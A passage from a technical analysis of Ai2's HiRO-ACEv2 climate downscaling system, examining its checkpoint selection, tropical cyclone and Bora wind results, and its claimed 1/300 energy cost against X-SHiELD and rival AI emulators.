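Perkins and colleagues disclosed that they chose HiROv1's checkpoint using maps from 2023, the same year for which they reported its extreme rain. After every ten rounds of training, they generated 3 km rain for 76 global maps from that year and measured the error in its distribution beyond the 99.99th percentile. They kept the checkpoint with the smallest error because this improved extremes more than choosing by the standard score, CRPS. The 76 maps are about 5% of the year, and the advantage from this overlap can't have been large, since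 the one-in-a-million rain rate still came out 22% too low.

For HiROv2, Kwa and colleagues instead kept each denoiser's checkpoint with the lowest CRPS on 162 maps of a region from India to just beyond the date line and from the equator to 35°N. CRPS averages over all points, most of which have ordinary weather, so choosing by it selects for accurate extremes less directly. They switched to CRPS because, after the five changes, the accuracy of the extremes fluctuated less during training and CRPS identified good checkpoints equally well.

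The 162 maps probably come from 2023. Their year isn't stated, but HiROv1's maps came from 2023, and that is the only year of data described apart from the training years. If so, the maps used for the choice make up about 1% of the test data. But they cover a region with many typhoons, so they probably contain a larger share of the year's extreme winds.

The test year may also have influenced the design. Kwa and colleagues show the benefit of their training changes on 2023, and if they used the same comparison to decide which changes to keep, they chose the final model partly for how well it did on that year. If they had tried ten versions whose one-in-a-million rain rates differed by about 2% through chance alone, picking the best could make the result look a percent or two more accurate than it would be on another year. This would matter for a claim that the model matches X-SHiELD to within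 3%, but it can't explain a rise in the rain rate from 78% of X-SHiELD's to at least 97%.

A fresh test would need only one more year of X-SHiELD data. Simulating that year would take about eight days on GFDL's supercomputer at the speed Perkins and colleagues report.

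## Hurricanes and mountain winds in the simulated output

Kwa and colleagues also examined individual events, which show more clearly than global statistics whether extreme winds occur in the right places. Most of these events are tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons. The rest are windstorms on the Croatian coast and a winter storm off Canada.

### Measuring a storm by its energy

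Forecasters usually rate a hurricane by its highest sustained wind, which doesn't depend on the storm's size. *Tropical Cyclone Destructive Potential by Integrated Kinetic Energy* (Powell and Reinhold, 2007) proposes integrated kinetic energy as a measure that accounts for size, to explain why Hurricane Katrina did so much more damage to the US Gulf Coast in 2005 than Hurricane Camille did in 1969. Katrina's peak wind at landfall was about 52 m/s and Camille's about 65 m/s, but Katrina's strong winds reached roughly twice as far from the centre.

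Integrated kinetic energy (IKE) is the energy of the moving air in a slice of the storm one metre deep, 10 m above the surface:

IKE = sum of ½ × ρ × U² × A × 1 m, over all grid cells where U is at least 18 m/s

Here U is the wind speed, A is the area of the cell, and ρ is the density of air, set to 1 kg/m³. The threshold of 18 m/s is the speed at which a tropical cyclone counts as a tropical storm. Kwa and colleagues sum over the 256 × 256 fine cells in a box of 8 by 8 degrees around the point of lowest pressure.

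For example, a slice with a radius of 100 km has a volume of π × 100,000² × 1, or 3.14 × 10¹⁰ cubic metres. If the wind blows at 25 m/s everywhere in it, each cubic metre holds ½ × 1 × 25² = 312.5 joules, for a total of 9.8 × 10¹² joules, or about 10 terajoules (TJ). Doubling either the radius or the wind speed would quadruple this total. Powell and Reinhold estimate that Camille had 63 TJ at landfall and Katrina 122 TJ.

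IKE is easier to get right than the highest wind because it is a sum over thousands of cells, so random errors largely cancel out, while the highest wind depends on a single cell. When Powell and Reinhold raised the highest wind in their map of Hurricane Andrew by 20%, the storm's IKE rose by only 0.18%. Errors in the same direction across the storm don't cancel, so raising all of Andrew's hurricane-force winds by 10% increased its IKE by 7.6%.

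The coarse input also gives the downscaling model a rough measure of a large storm's energy, because the box covers 64 coarse cells and the strong winds extend over many of them. The input contains much less information about the single strongest cell.

A good IKE score is more relevant to storm surge and waves than to building damage, for which IKE can be misleading. Powell and Reinhold use IKE from winds above 18 m/s as a guide to surge and waves, which depend on wind over a large area of sea. Andrew had winds of 68 m/s when it reached Florida in 1992 and caused insured losses of $22 billion (in 2006 dollars), but its IKE was only 20 TJ. Hurricane Isabel had an IKE of 174 TJ at its landfall in 2003, with winds of 47 m/s. Kantha objected in a published comment that the worst damage at landfall is usually in a strip along the coast, so energy summed over the whole storm is better suited to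 hurricanes in the open ocean.

### Seventy-two cyclones from the held-out year

To find cyclones in the coarse data, Kwa and colleagues used TempestExtremes, a program that finds storms in weather maps and tracks them over time. It looks for a point of low pressure surrounded by a closed ring of higher pressure. The storm must last at least 54 hours and have a warm core, which most winter storms lack. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes the rules for Ai2's emulators, which require the air between about 250 and 400 hPa, roughly 7 to 10 km up, to be at least 0.4 °C warmer at the centre than farther out.

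The program found 72 cyclones in the coarsened X-SHiELD data for 2023. For each one, Kwa and colleagues took the six-hourly map with the strongest coarse wind and had HiROv2 generate eight versions at 3 km. Because this is a perfect-prediction test, each version can be compared with the X-SHiELD original.

| Measure | HiROv2 compared with X-SHiELD |
|---|---|
| IKE | Typical error of 0.7 TJ; below 1 TJ even for storms with winds above 50 m/s |
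| Highest wind | Wide scatter; too low in storms above about 40 m/s |
| Average wind at each distance from the centre | Very similar shape, peak and radius of strongest wind |
| Average wind in the innermost ring | About 20% too high |

An error of 0.7 TJ is 7% of the energy in the example disc. It would be about 1% of Camille's energy, but 70% of the energy in a weak storm with only 1 TJ. Kwa and colleagues give no percentage errors for weak storms. They also don't report how well smooth interpolation of the coarse map would do, so it isn't clear how much of the accuracy comes from the 3 km detail.

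Part of the shortfall in the highest winds would appear even with a perfect downscaling model. Suppose a coarse map fits storms with peak winds of 40, 50 and 60 m/s equally well. The model should then generate all three equally often, with an average of 50 m/s. That average is 10 m/s too low if X-SHiELD's own storm reached 60 m/s, and 10 m/s too high if it reached only 40 m/s. A comparison limited to X-SHiELD's strongest storms consists mostly of cases where the average is too low.

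Two other results suggest that the true bias is smaller than the comparison of individual storms implies. HiROv2 matches X-SHiELD's most extreme winds to within 3% when all places and times are pooled. Across the whole range of storms tested, its cyclones also show the same relationship as X-SHiELD's between the highest wind speed and how far from the storm's centre it occurs.

The error in the innermost ring has a different cause. Kwa and colleagues averaged the wind in rings around the cell with the lowest pressure. In X-SHiELD's storms, the calm eye is nearly round, so the innermost ring contains mostly light wind. HiROv2's eyes are more lopsided, so that ring includes some of the strong wind on one side. The ring is small and hardly affects IKE, but the error matters to anyone studying the structure of the eye.

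### A typhoon near the Philippines

One of the 72 storms is a typhoon near the Philippines on 27 October 2023, with winds above 75 m/s (270 km/h) in X-SHiELD. It is probably the storm for which Perkins and colleagues generated 128 rain maps with HiROv1, since the place and simulated date are the same. HiROv2 also generates the storm's wind and pressure, so it is possible to check whether the rain, wind and pressure are consistent with each other.

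The generated storm broadly resembles X-SHiELD's. Its heaviest rain is at the centre, with separate bands farther out, and more rain falls where the air moves over land. The strongest wind forms a ring around the eye, and the wind drops where the storm crosses the coast. The outer rain bands are less continuous than X-SHiELD's, and wind and pressure are less symmetrical within about one degree of the centre. Kwa and colleagues found much the same in all eight versions.

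The extreme values are less reliable. The eight versions differ widely in their heaviest rain. X-SHiELD's value lies within their range, so the spread is informative, but a user who generates only one version could get a peak far from X-SHiELD's. Other cyclones from 2023 show a similarly wide spread. The highest wind is too low across the ensemble.

HiROv2 makes the pressure at the typhoon's centre too low and the peak wind too weak. In X-SHiELD's typhoon, the distribution of pressure values stops abruptly at the lowest pressure in the eye, but HiROv2 produces values below that minimum. In real cyclones, lower central pressure normally goes with stronger wind. HiROv2 learned how the two go together from examples, and no equation in the model forces them to balance.

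### Jumps between six-hour steps

A hurricane's track and general strength change continuously in the coarse emulator, but HiROv2 processes each six-hourly map separately. The fine details at noon are therefore linked to those at 06:00 only through the coarse weather and the terrain.

Kwa and colleagues show the effect in a strong North Atlantic hurricane from the X-SHiELD data. In each of the eight versions, the highest wind speed and the lowest pressure change more erratically from step to step than they do in X-SHiELD.

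Suppose the coarse map leaves the peak wind uncertain by a standard deviation of 5 m/s. Even if the storm doesn't change, the jump in peak wind between two successive maps will have a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7 m/s. Averaging the peak winds of eight versions of each map reduces this to about 2.5 m/s. The average gives a smoother curve of the storm's strength, but not a sequence of maps that shows one storm developing.

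Whether this matters depends on whether a study needs to connect one map with the next:

| Use | Effect of the jumps |
|---|---|
| How often the wind at a place exceeds a threshold | None, because each map counts separately |
| Average rain or wind over many years | Negligible |
| Comparing storms using one map of each | None |
| How quickly a hurricane strengthens | Random jumps can hide the real change |
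| How long a dangerous wind lasts at a place | Long spells break up into shorter ones |
| Waves or storm surge calculated from successive maps | The wind that drives the water changes abruptly |
| Total rain from a slow-moving storm | Rain bands don't stay in place, so local totals come out too even |

A storm's highest wind over its lifetime can mislead in a less obvious way. With the same spread of 5 m/s, the highest of 20 independent values averages about 9 m/s above the mean, so a hurricane that stays equally strong for 20 steps would appear much stronger than it does in a typical map. X-SHiELD's peak wind also fluctuates, but successive values are related, so there are fewer independent chances of a very high one. Kwa and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing one map per storm based on its coarse wind.

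The effects of mountains are more consistent between successive output maps, because HiROv2 receives the same surface heights at every step. A windward slope that gets extra rain at 06:00 tends to get it again at noon. Kwa and colleagues plan to make successive maps more consistent in future versions.

### Cyclones in the free-running decade

In a free-running simulation, the coarse emulator also has to form cyclones in realistic numbers and at realistic strengths. Kwa and colleagues ran the tracking program on the first of their five ten-year simulations and on the matching decade of coarsened X-SHiELD data.

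| | X-SHiELD | Coarse emulator |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclones per year | 75.3 ± 6.8 | 69.0 ± 6.6 |
| Cyclones in ten years with a coarse peak wind below 18 m/s | 365 | 281 |
| Cyclones in ten years with a coarse peak wind above 18 m/s | 388 | 409 |

The emulator forms about 8% fewer cyclones than X-SHiELD, a gap of 6.3 a year. If the ± figures are standard deviations of the yearly counts, that gap is about twice its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance alone. The first version's emulator had a larger error, forming about ten a year too many. According to *ACE2*, the version of that model trained on the ERA5 reanalysis produced about 28% too many.

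All the shortfall is in weak storms. The emulator has 84 fewer of these than X-SHiELD, a much larger gap than chance would explain. It also has 21 more strong storms, which could be due to chance in a sample of about 400. But the median storm is also about 1 m/s stronger, which suggests the whole distribution has shifted slightly.

The tracking program is also most likely to miss weak storms, because small irregularities in the pressure field can break the closed ring it looks for. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports that the same program found 65.4 storms a year in ERA5 after one method of transferring the data to a 1° grid and 51.0 after another, which had introduced noise in the pressure field. That difference of 14 storms a year is more than twice the gap between the emulator and X-SHiELD, although those two share a grid and the emulator learned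 from data prepared in the same way.

X-SHiELD's 75 cyclones a year can't be compared directly with the 80 to 90 named storms that form in the real world, because forecasters and the tracking program use different rules for what counts as a storm.

Perkins and colleagues linked the first emulator's excess rain over the tropical northwest Pacific to its surplus of cyclones. The new emulator has a similar pattern of rain errors in the tropical west Pacific even though it forms too few cyclones worldwide, which casts doubt on that explanation. Unless it still forms too many in that region, something other than excess cyclones must contribute to the errors.

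### How coarse errors reach the 3 km maps

Kwa and colleagues downscaled every cyclone from the free-running decade eight times, counting each version as one eighth of a storm. They then compared the storms' integrated kinetic energy with that of X-SHiELD's cyclones at 3 km. The two distributions are similar up to about the 75th percentile. Above that, the HiRO-ACEv2 distribution extends to higher energies, so its most energetic storms are too energetic or too frequent.

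The coarse emulator is the cause. HiROv2 doesn't correct its input, so if the emulator makes a storm too strong at 100 km, HiROv2 also makes it too strong at 3 km, generating the kind of storm that X-SHiELD would have under the same coarse map.

IKE magnifies such errors because energy depends on the square of the wind speed. The median coarse peak wind of X-SHiELD's cyclones is about 18 m/s, so an extra 1 m/s adds about 5.5% for a typical storm. If the wind rises by the same percentage throughout the storm at 3 km, the storm's energy rises by about 11%. IKE increases further because some cells just below the 18 m/s threshold now exceed it and are included in the total.

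The same threshold makes IKE unsuitable for coarse data. Suppose half of a coarse cell has wind at 24 m/s and the other half has wind from the same direction at 10 m/s. Their average, 17 m/s, is below the threshold, so the cell would add nothing to the coarse IKE even though half of it has tropical-storm winds. Kwa and colleagues therefore compare coarse storms by their highest wind and use IKE only at 3 km.

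The surplus of high-energy storms can be consistent with the global distribution of winds from the complete system, in which speeds from about 35 to 80 m/s are slightly too rare. The global distribution covers only one simulated year, while the cyclone comparison covers ten. A storm can also have more energy because winds of 20 to 30 m/s cover a larger area, even if its peak wind speed is no higher.

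The free-running cyclones closely resemble X-SHiELD's in structure. Their average wind at each distance from the centre follows nearly the same curve, with a peak at most 1 m/s higher. The wind near the centre is slightly too strong, as in the perfect-prediction test. HiROv2 introduces this error whichever coarse data it receives, whereas the surplus of energetic storms comes from the emulator.

The longer tail would lead someone to overestimate how often very energetic hurricanes occur, relative to X-SHiELD. It matters less to someone who wants many examples of strong hurricanes to study. A researcher could reduce the error by giving less weight to the strongest simulated storms, so that the distribution of the storms' coarse winds matches X-SHiELD's.

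### A Bora event in Croatia

The Bora tests HiROv2 differently, because mountains determine where this wind is strongest. Its hourly average speed commonly exceeds 20 m/s, with gusts of up to 50 or even 70 m/s (Grisogono and Belušić, 2009, *A review of recent advances in understanding the … properties of the severe Bora wind*). HiROv2 gives one wind speed for each 3 km cell, so such gusts don't appear in its output.

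Grisogono and Belušić explain that severe Bora depends mainly on waves in the air above the mountains. Researchers had long thought of the Bora as just cold air falling down the slope. Air that crosses the ridge rises and sinks in a wave, much as a river does over a submerged rock. When the wave becomes steep enough, it breaks and drives fast air down the sheltered side. Gaps in the range add narrow jets of wind.

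Kwa and colleagues chose a Bora event from X-SHiELD's simulation of 2023 and generated 16 versions of it from the coarsened data. Over land, the strongest generated winds blow down the slopes, as they should. The regional distribution of wind speeds agrees well with X-SHiELD's, but the places with the strongest wind differ from one version to the next.

Some of this variation is legitimate, because HiROv2 receives wind data only at 10 m, and whether the waves break depends on the wind and temperature higher up. The same coarse map can therefore correspond to different wind patterns along the coast. But even when the regional distribution is good, the wind simulated for a particular town may be wrong.

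### Ten years of wind at Senj

Senj, a town on the Croatian coast, is known for its Bora wind. The Vratnik Pass, a gap in the mountains, lies 7.5 km upwind of the town (Golem, Večenaj and colleagues, 2023, *The effect of orography on bora wind turbulence*). This distance spans only two or three cells on the 3 km grid.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the wind at Senj for 2014 to 2023 as wind roses, which show how often and how hard the wind blows from each direction. They made one for each of three sources: X-SHiELD, HiROv2 working from coarsened X-SHiELD data, and the complete system running freely. All three clearly show the frequent Bora wind from the east and east-north-east, but both AI results are about 15% too low in those directions.

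The error is almost the same when HiROv2 receives X-SHiELD's own coarse weather instead of the coarse emulator's, so it must come mainly from HiROv2. A better emulator would therefore not improve the results at Senj. Nine of the ten years were also training years, so unfamiliar conditions can't be the main reason HiROv2 underestimates the Bora.

One possible reason is that HiROv2 sometimes misplaces the jet that the pass repeatedly produces at Senj. If it puts the jet elsewhere along the coast, the region as a whole could have the right mix of wind speeds while Senj gets too little wind. This would fit the single Bora event, in which the strongest winds moved about. The extra weight on tropical squares in training may also have contributed, but Kwa and colleagues don't show how a version trained without it performs at Senj.

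Kwa and colleagues don't specify whether the 15% refers to the wind's speed or how often it blows. This matters for planning because the force of wind on a building grows with the square of its speed, so speeds that are 15% too low would mean forces that are about 28% too low. Either way, the output would need a local correction before being used to design a bridge or choose a site for wind turbines near Senj.

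X-SHiELD itself may be wrong at Senj, and Kwa and colleagues don't compare it with measurements there. Other physics-based models have simulated the town's winds poorly. Josipović, Obermann-Hellhund and colleagues (*Croatian Meteorological Journal*, 2018) tested a regional climate model on six strong events between December 1999 and November 2000. The highest wind at Senj averaged 11.5 m/s in the measurements, 19 m/s in the model's 3 km version and 10 m/s in its 12 km version. The finer grid reproduced the breaking waves, which the coarser one missed, but made the jet at Senj much too strong.

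By contrast, *Modelski sustav AdriSC* (2020), a talk on a high-resolution modelling system for the Adriatic, reports that the system underestimates extreme Bora winds at low-lying stations, especially Senj. A 15% difference from X-SHiELD is smaller than the 65% by which the 3 km regional model exceeded the measurements. It could make HiRO-ACEv2 either more or less realistic, depending on whether X-SHiELD overestimates or underestimates the winds.

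### A winter storm off Vancouver Island

The free-running simulation also produced a storm west of Vancouver Island, on Canada's Pacific coast, with an atmospheric river feeding it from the southwest. An atmospheric river is a long, narrow band of moist air that can bring heavy rain when it meets mountains. At 3 km, the storm has bands of rain around its centre and a realistic texture over the ocean, and the rain strengthens as the storm moves over high ground.

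This evidence is qualitative, because X-SHiELD has no corresponding storm to compare with this one and Kwa and colleagues chose the example. It still shows that the system can form such a storm on its own and give it plausible detail.

The only direct comparison for this type of weather covers rain and uses HiROv1. Perkins and colleagues gave HiROv1 coarsened X-SHiELD output of an atmospheric river reaching the US west coast. The model recovered the heavier rain over the coastal mountains and the scattered showers in the cooler air behind the front, both of which interpolation had smoothed away. The other versions of the storm it generated looked very similar, probably because the mountains fix the position of much of the rain. Versions of a hurricane over open water differ more because there is no terrain to fix where the rain falls.

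## What the 1/300 cost figure includes, and how other AI systems compare

The "cost" in Ai2's 1/300 claim is energy, not money or time. Kwa and colleagues estimate that HiRO-ACEv2 uses roughly 0.3% as much energy as X-SHiELD to produce a year of global 3 km data. The estimate covers only running the finished system, not training it or running the X-SHiELD simulation it learned from.

### Reconstructing the figure

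Perkins and colleagues report that X-SHiELD used 74.6 gigajoules (GJ) per simulated year, or about 20,700 kilowatt-hours. Its 27,648 cores belong to 288 processors, which AMD rates at 360 W each. At 0.12 simulated years a day, one simulated year takes 8.33 days, so the rated power of the processors gives

288 × 360 W × 8.33 days = 74.6 GJ

This matches the published figure, which suggests that Perkins and colleagues calculated it from the rating rather than measuring it. If so, the figure leaves out memory, networking and cooling.

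Nearly all of HiRO-ACEv2's energy goes into downscaling. The coarse emulator simulates a year in under five minutes, but downscaling that year for the whole globe takes about 2.75 days on one B200, a graphics processor (GPU) that NVIDIA rates at up to 1,000 W:

1,000 W × 2.75 days = 0.24 GJ

Downscaling a year with HiRO-ACEv2 therefore uses 0.32% of X-SHiELD's 74.6 GJ, or 1/314, so the 1/300 claim holds if both sides count only the processors. A complete server with eight B200s draws up to 14.3 kW, according to NVIDIA, or about 1.8 kW per GPU. At that power, downscaling a year would use 0.57% of X-SHiELD's energy. But a fair comparison would also count the rest of the supercomputer that ran X-SHiELD. If that increased X-SHiELD's energy by half, HiRO-ACEv2's share would be 0.38%, or about 1/260.

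Some of the saving may come from hardware. X-SHiELD's processors are general-purpose AMD chips released in 2022, whereas the B200 is a newer chip designed for AI. If a GPU version of X-SHiELD used a third of the energy, HiRO-ACEv2's energy advantage would shrink from about 300-fold to 100-fold. Converting such a model to run on GPUs used to take years, but Gavin reports that AI agents have quickly converted a full ocean model without compromising its physics.

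### Why the time saving is smaller

With eight B200s, downscaling a year takes 2.75 / 8 days, or about 8 hours. X-SHiELD takes 8.33 days, so HiRO-ACEv2 is about 24.2 times faster. It also uses less power. The eight GPUs draw 8 kW, while X-SHiELD's processors draw 104 kW, 13 times as much. Multiplying 24.2 by 13 gives the 314-fold energy saving.

However, Kwa and colleagues report a 33-fold speed-up on eight GPUs. This would require downscaling a year in about 6 hours, or 2.0 days of work for a single GPU instead of 2.75. Rounding in X-SHiELD's speed can't explain the difference, because at 2.75 days, any value that rounds to 0.12 simulated years a day gives a speed-up between 23 and 25. A 33-fold speed-up would also imply an energy saving of about 430-fold, so the published speed-up and energy saving can't both come from the same timing.

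The difference may partly depend on how much of the globe is counted. One 16-by-16-degree square takes 12 minutes per simulated year on a B200 GPU. With one-degree overlaps, covering the whole globe takes 288 squares, or 2.4 days of GPU time per simulated year. Covering only the band between 65°S and 65°N takes 216 squares, or 1.8 days. The 33-fold speed-up implies a time between these two. The 2.75-day figure is higher than both, perhaps because a global run also writes about 1.5 terabytes of output per simulated year. Kwa and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so the speed-up is best read as 24- to 33-fold.

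Adding GPUs makes HiROv2 finish sooner without using much more energy, because it generates each square of each map independently. Eighty B200s could downscale a year of global maps in under an hour. X-SHiELD is harder to speed up this way because each time step depends on the one before, and processors working on neighbouring areas have to exchange data at every step.

### What the figure leaves out

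The largest omission from the 1/300 figure is the X-SHiELD run, which used more than 800 GJ. For comparison, Perkins and colleagues cite an estimate of 4,600 GJ for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Training the first version of HiRO-ACE took another 6 to 8 GJ. The emulator trained for seven days and the downscaling model for four, each on eight NVIDIA H100 AI chips.

Kwa and colleagues give no energy figure for training HiRO-ACEv2. Its emulator is wider than its predecessor and was trained on more data, but its downscaling model went through fewer training examples than HiROv1, so the total could be higher or lower. Simulating the 90 years of SHiELD data used for pretraining would add only about 0.2 GJ, by the rule of thumb that computing grows with the cube of the grid refinement. Trial runs could add more. For example, Perkins and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of the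 emulator and released one.

Manufacturing contributes less. NVIDIA estimates that making a board with eight B200s emits the equivalent of 2,274 kg of carbon dioxide. If the board ran continuously for five years, 2.75 days on one of its GPUs would account for about 0.4 kg of that.

The comparison also doesn't account for a difference in output. X-SHiELD simulates the full three-dimensional atmosphere at 3 km, including temperature, humidity, clouds and vertical wind. HiRO-ACEv2 produces only rain, surface wind and sea level pressure at that resolution, so it can't replace X-SHiELD for someone who needs the temperature in a mountain valley or the speed of rising air inside a thunderstorm.

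### Sharing the training run over many years

The X-SHiELD run and the training are fixed costs, so their share per year of output falls as people generate more years. Eleven simulated years at 74.6 GJ come to 821 GJ. Adding 7 GJ for training, the middle of the range for the first version, gives the energy per year of output when users generate N years:

energy per year = 828 / N + 0.24 GJ

| Global years generated | Including X-SHiELD run and training | Compared with X-SHiELD | Including training only | Compared with X-SHiELD |
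|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83 GJ | 11% more | 0.94 GJ | 1/80 |
| 100 | 8.5 GJ | 1/9 | 0.31 GJ | 1/240 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 GJ | 1/70 | 0.24 GJ | 1/300 |

If HiRO-ACEv2 generated only ten global years in its lifetime, it would use more energy in total than running X-SHiELD for those ten years. If it generated 1,000 years, it would use 1/70 as much energy as X-SHiELD. The energy used to run it would exceed its fixed energy use only after about 3,500 years.

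The 1/300 figure applies to a researcher who downloads the finished system, because the X-SHiELD run has already been done. Perkins and colleagues note that the run also has many other scientific uses. If a modelling centre wants to build an emulator of its own storm-resolving model, the figures that include the physics run are more appropriate, unless it already has a long simulation.

A shorter training simulation would reduce the fixed energy use. Brenowitz and colleagues write that the part of cBottle that adds fine detail can learn from as little as four weeks of storm-resolving data. Four weeks of X-SHiELD would take only about 6 GJ, but would include about six tropical cyclones, probably too few for learning the extremes that HiROv2 is meant to reproduce. The coarse emulator needs much more data. Even with nine years of X-SHiELD, it did clearly worse without pretraining.

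### Savings for a single region

Few studies need the whole globe at 3 km. Kwa and colleagues report how long it takes to downscale one year for a single 16-by-16-degree square on three types of GPU. The table gives the energy each GPU would use if it ran at the power limit listed in NVIDIA's *Benchmarks*.

| GPU | Power limit | Time per simulated year | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 1,000 W | 12 minutes | 0.72 MJ |
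| H100 | 700 W | 15 minutes | 0.63 MJ |
| L40S | 350 W | 30 minutes | 0.63 MJ |

All three GPUs use about 0.2 kilowatt-hours, as much as a 2 kW kettle uses in six minutes. The slower GPUs use slightly less energy than the B200, so people without the newest hardware wait longer but don't use more energy. The first version took 45 minutes on an H100 to produce only rain. HiROv2 produces four fields in a third of the time, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to better code.

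They state that downscaling a single square reduces the cost by up to a further factor of about 250, which is roughly how many squares fit on the global grid without overlapping. Multiplying this by 300 gives a 75,000-fold saving over X-SHiELD, which is a global model. For studying a small area such as Croatia, the realistic alternative is a regional physics model. A square on the equator covers about 0.6% of the Earth's surface, so a regional model that needed as much energy per square kilometre as X-SHiELD would use about 0.46 GJ a year there. HiROv2 needs about 640 times less. This saving is larger than the global 300-fold one, partly because squares at high latitudes cover less ground but take just as long to generate.

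The coarse emulator takes up less than 0.1% of the running time for a global year on one GPU, but about 11% for a single regional square on an H100. A user who wants several versions of the same weather can run the emulator once and downscale its output many times.

Studies of selected storms need even less computing. The free-running decade contained 690 tropical cyclones, and Kwa and colleagues generated eight versions of each, or 5,520 maps in total. A B200 generates a year of 1,460 maps in 12 minutes, or about half a second per map, so the whole set would take about 45 minutes. Simulating the coarse decade beforehand takes about 19 minutes on an H100.

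### Fewer runs of the denoiser

HiROv2 runs its denoisers 35 times to generate each square. Ai2 is working on a version that could be more than ten times faster through distillation, in which a second network learns to reproduce the result of many denoising steps in one or a few.

A tenfold speed-up would lower the energy needed to simulate a global year from 0.24 to about 0.024 GJ, or 1/3,000 of what X-SHiELD uses. But if the energy for the X-SHiELD run and training is spread over 1,000 simulated years, the total saving would rise only from 70-fold to about 88-fold, because the X-SHiELD run would already account for most of the energy. The main benefit would be to users with one GPU, who could simulate a global year in under seven hours instead of almost three days.

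A distilled network skips most of the steps, so it might also generate too few of the rarest storms, even if the storms it does generate are realistic. Ai2 would need to repeat its one-in-a-million test on the faster version.

Other researchers start with designs that need fewer runs of the network. In *An intercomparison of generative machine learning methods for downscaling precipitation* (2025), diffusion models with 25 steps took 61 times as much computing as a single ordinary network. Flow matching, a related method that learns a more direct path from noise to data, took 31 times as much, and generative adversarial networks, which produce a map in one run, took two to three times as much. No model was consistently best on both day-to-day weather and long-term climate.

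*CORDEX-ML-Bench* (2026), a comparison of AI systems for regional downscaling, reports that some diffusion models need hundreds or thousands of runs per map. HiROv2's 35 runs are few by comparison.

### Four designs

| System | Coarse to fine grid | Training source | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiRO-ACEv2 | 100 to 3 km | X-SHiELD, plus SHiELD for pretraining | Steps through time, then adds detail |
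| cBottle | 100 to 5 km | ERA5 and ICON, a storm-resolving model | Generates each moment separately, then adds detail |
| GenFocal | 150 to 25 km | CESM2, a conventional climate model, and ERA5 | Corrects an existing simulation, then adds detail |
| LUCIE with downscaling | 300 to 28 km | ERA5 | Steps through time, then adds detail |

All four systems use a diffusion model to add fine detail. They differ mainly in where the coarse weather comes from and what the fine output is meant to match.

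### Generating the climate without time steps

cBottle, NVIDIA's system, has no equivalent of HiRO-ACEv2's six-hour step. A user specifies the date, the time of day and the month's average sea temperatures, and a diffusion model generates a possible state of the global atmosphere from noise. A state for 09:00 and one for 10:00 on the same day are independent and can have entirely different storms.

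Brenowitz and colleagues give three reasons for this design. Errors can't build up from one step to the next, so the simulation can't drift or become unstable, as one of the 1,000-year runs of ACE2S-SHiELD+ did. Different GPUs can generate different maps at the same time. Users can request a rare event instead of searching through decades of output for one.

To make such requests possible, the team used historical cyclone positions to train a second network to recognise tropical cyclones in noisy maps. As cBottle removes noise, this network steers the map towards having cyclones where the user wants them. In the team's example, all three requested cyclones appeared in the right places. Users can also request a cyclone on the equator, where real ones almost never form, but this only partly works.

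Storms generated on request are useful as examples, but they don't show how often such storms occur. To estimate that, a researcher still has to generate many ordinary states and count the storms. Brenowitz and colleagues did this for every hour from 1940 to 2021, and the coarse maps alone took about 1,024 hours of H100 time.

That works out at about 5 seconds per map. HiRO-ACEv2's emulator, at 775 simulated years a day on the same type of GPU, takes about 0.08 seconds. The two produce different fields on different grids, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but stepping through time seems to take dozens of times less GPU time per map. One reason is that the emulator runs its network once per step, while a diffusion model runs its network many times per map.

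cBottle's coarse half also varies too little on the largest scales. Its long-term warming trend is only half as large as the observed one, and the main pattern of pressure variation around the Arctic is about 20% too weak. Brenowitz and colleagues attribute both faults to the measures they took to stop the model from memorising its training data.

### What time steps make possible

Because HiRO-ACEv2's coarse emulator steps through time, a researcher can follow a hurricane from formation to landfall, measure how long heavy rain lasts over a region, or study how a storm changes from day to day. None of this is possible with independent states. The output also has the same form as a physics-based climate model's, so existing tools work on it directly, including the cyclone-tracking program that Kwa and colleagues used.

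The advantage is smaller at 3 km. HiRO-ACEv2 can show a storm's path, but the jumps between successive maps keep it from reliably showing how the storm's eye or rain bands develop.

Searching the output is easier than with a storm-resolving model, because the search is done at 100 km resolution. Simulating a thousand years at that resolution takes about 1.3 days on one H100. But if a study needs examples of an event that occurs once in 10,000 years, a system like cBottle could produce them much sooner, if it represents such events correctly.

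### Correcting a climate model first

GenFocal, developed mainly at Google, works with simulations from conventional climate models. *Regional climate risk assessment from climate models using probabilistic machine learning* (Wan, Lopez-Gomez and colleagues, 2024) points out that these simulations don't correspond to observed weather day by day, so there are no matched pairs of simulated and observed weather to learn a correction from. GenFocal's first network instead learns to transform the simulated weather so that its overall statistics match ERA5's. A diffusion model then refines the result from 150 to 25 km and from daily averages to one map every two hours.

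GenFocal was trained on data from 1980 to 1999. In tests on 2010 to 2019, it reproduced ERA5's statistics for North Atlantic tropical cyclones, even though the coarse simulations contained too few cyclones. HiROv2 can't do this because it doesn't correct its input. For extreme summer heat in the United States, GenFocal reduced the average error by more than 35% compared with two established statistical methods.

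GenFocal also deals with the jumps between successive maps. Its diffusion model generates short sequences of a day or more, and the software makes overlapping sequences agree as it generates them. This lets it simulate week-long heatwaves and complete cyclone tracks. Ai2 plans to improve continuity in HiROv2 too, and GenFocal's method is one possible way to do it. However, a 3 km map has about 60 times as many cells per unit of area as a 25 km map, so generating several at once would take far more memory.

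The drawback of GenFocal's approach is its coarse output. At 25 km resolution, one or two grid cells span a hurricane's eye, and individual thunderstorms are too small to show up. This hardly matters for a heatwave over several states, but it does for a cloudburst or the jet of wind at Senj.

### A lighter emulator

*High-Resolution Climate Projections Using Diffusion-Based Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator* (Guan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer in design to HiRO-ACEv2. Its coarse emulator, LUCIE, steps through time on a 300 km grid. LUCIE trains in 2.4 hours on one A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, and simulates 6,000 years a day. A diffusion model then refines the output to 28 km.

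LUCIE is about eight times as fast as HiRO-ACEv2's emulator, on an older GPU. In a system like HiRO-ACEv2, a faster emulator would save almost no time when producing global output, because downscaling takes nearly all the time. The speed matters more to someone who wants to simulate tens of thousands of years at coarse resolution and add detail for only a few storms. Like HiROv2, Guan and colleagues' downscaling model carries over errors from its emulator, and a 300 km cell contains less information about a storm than a 100 km cell.

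### Regional physics models

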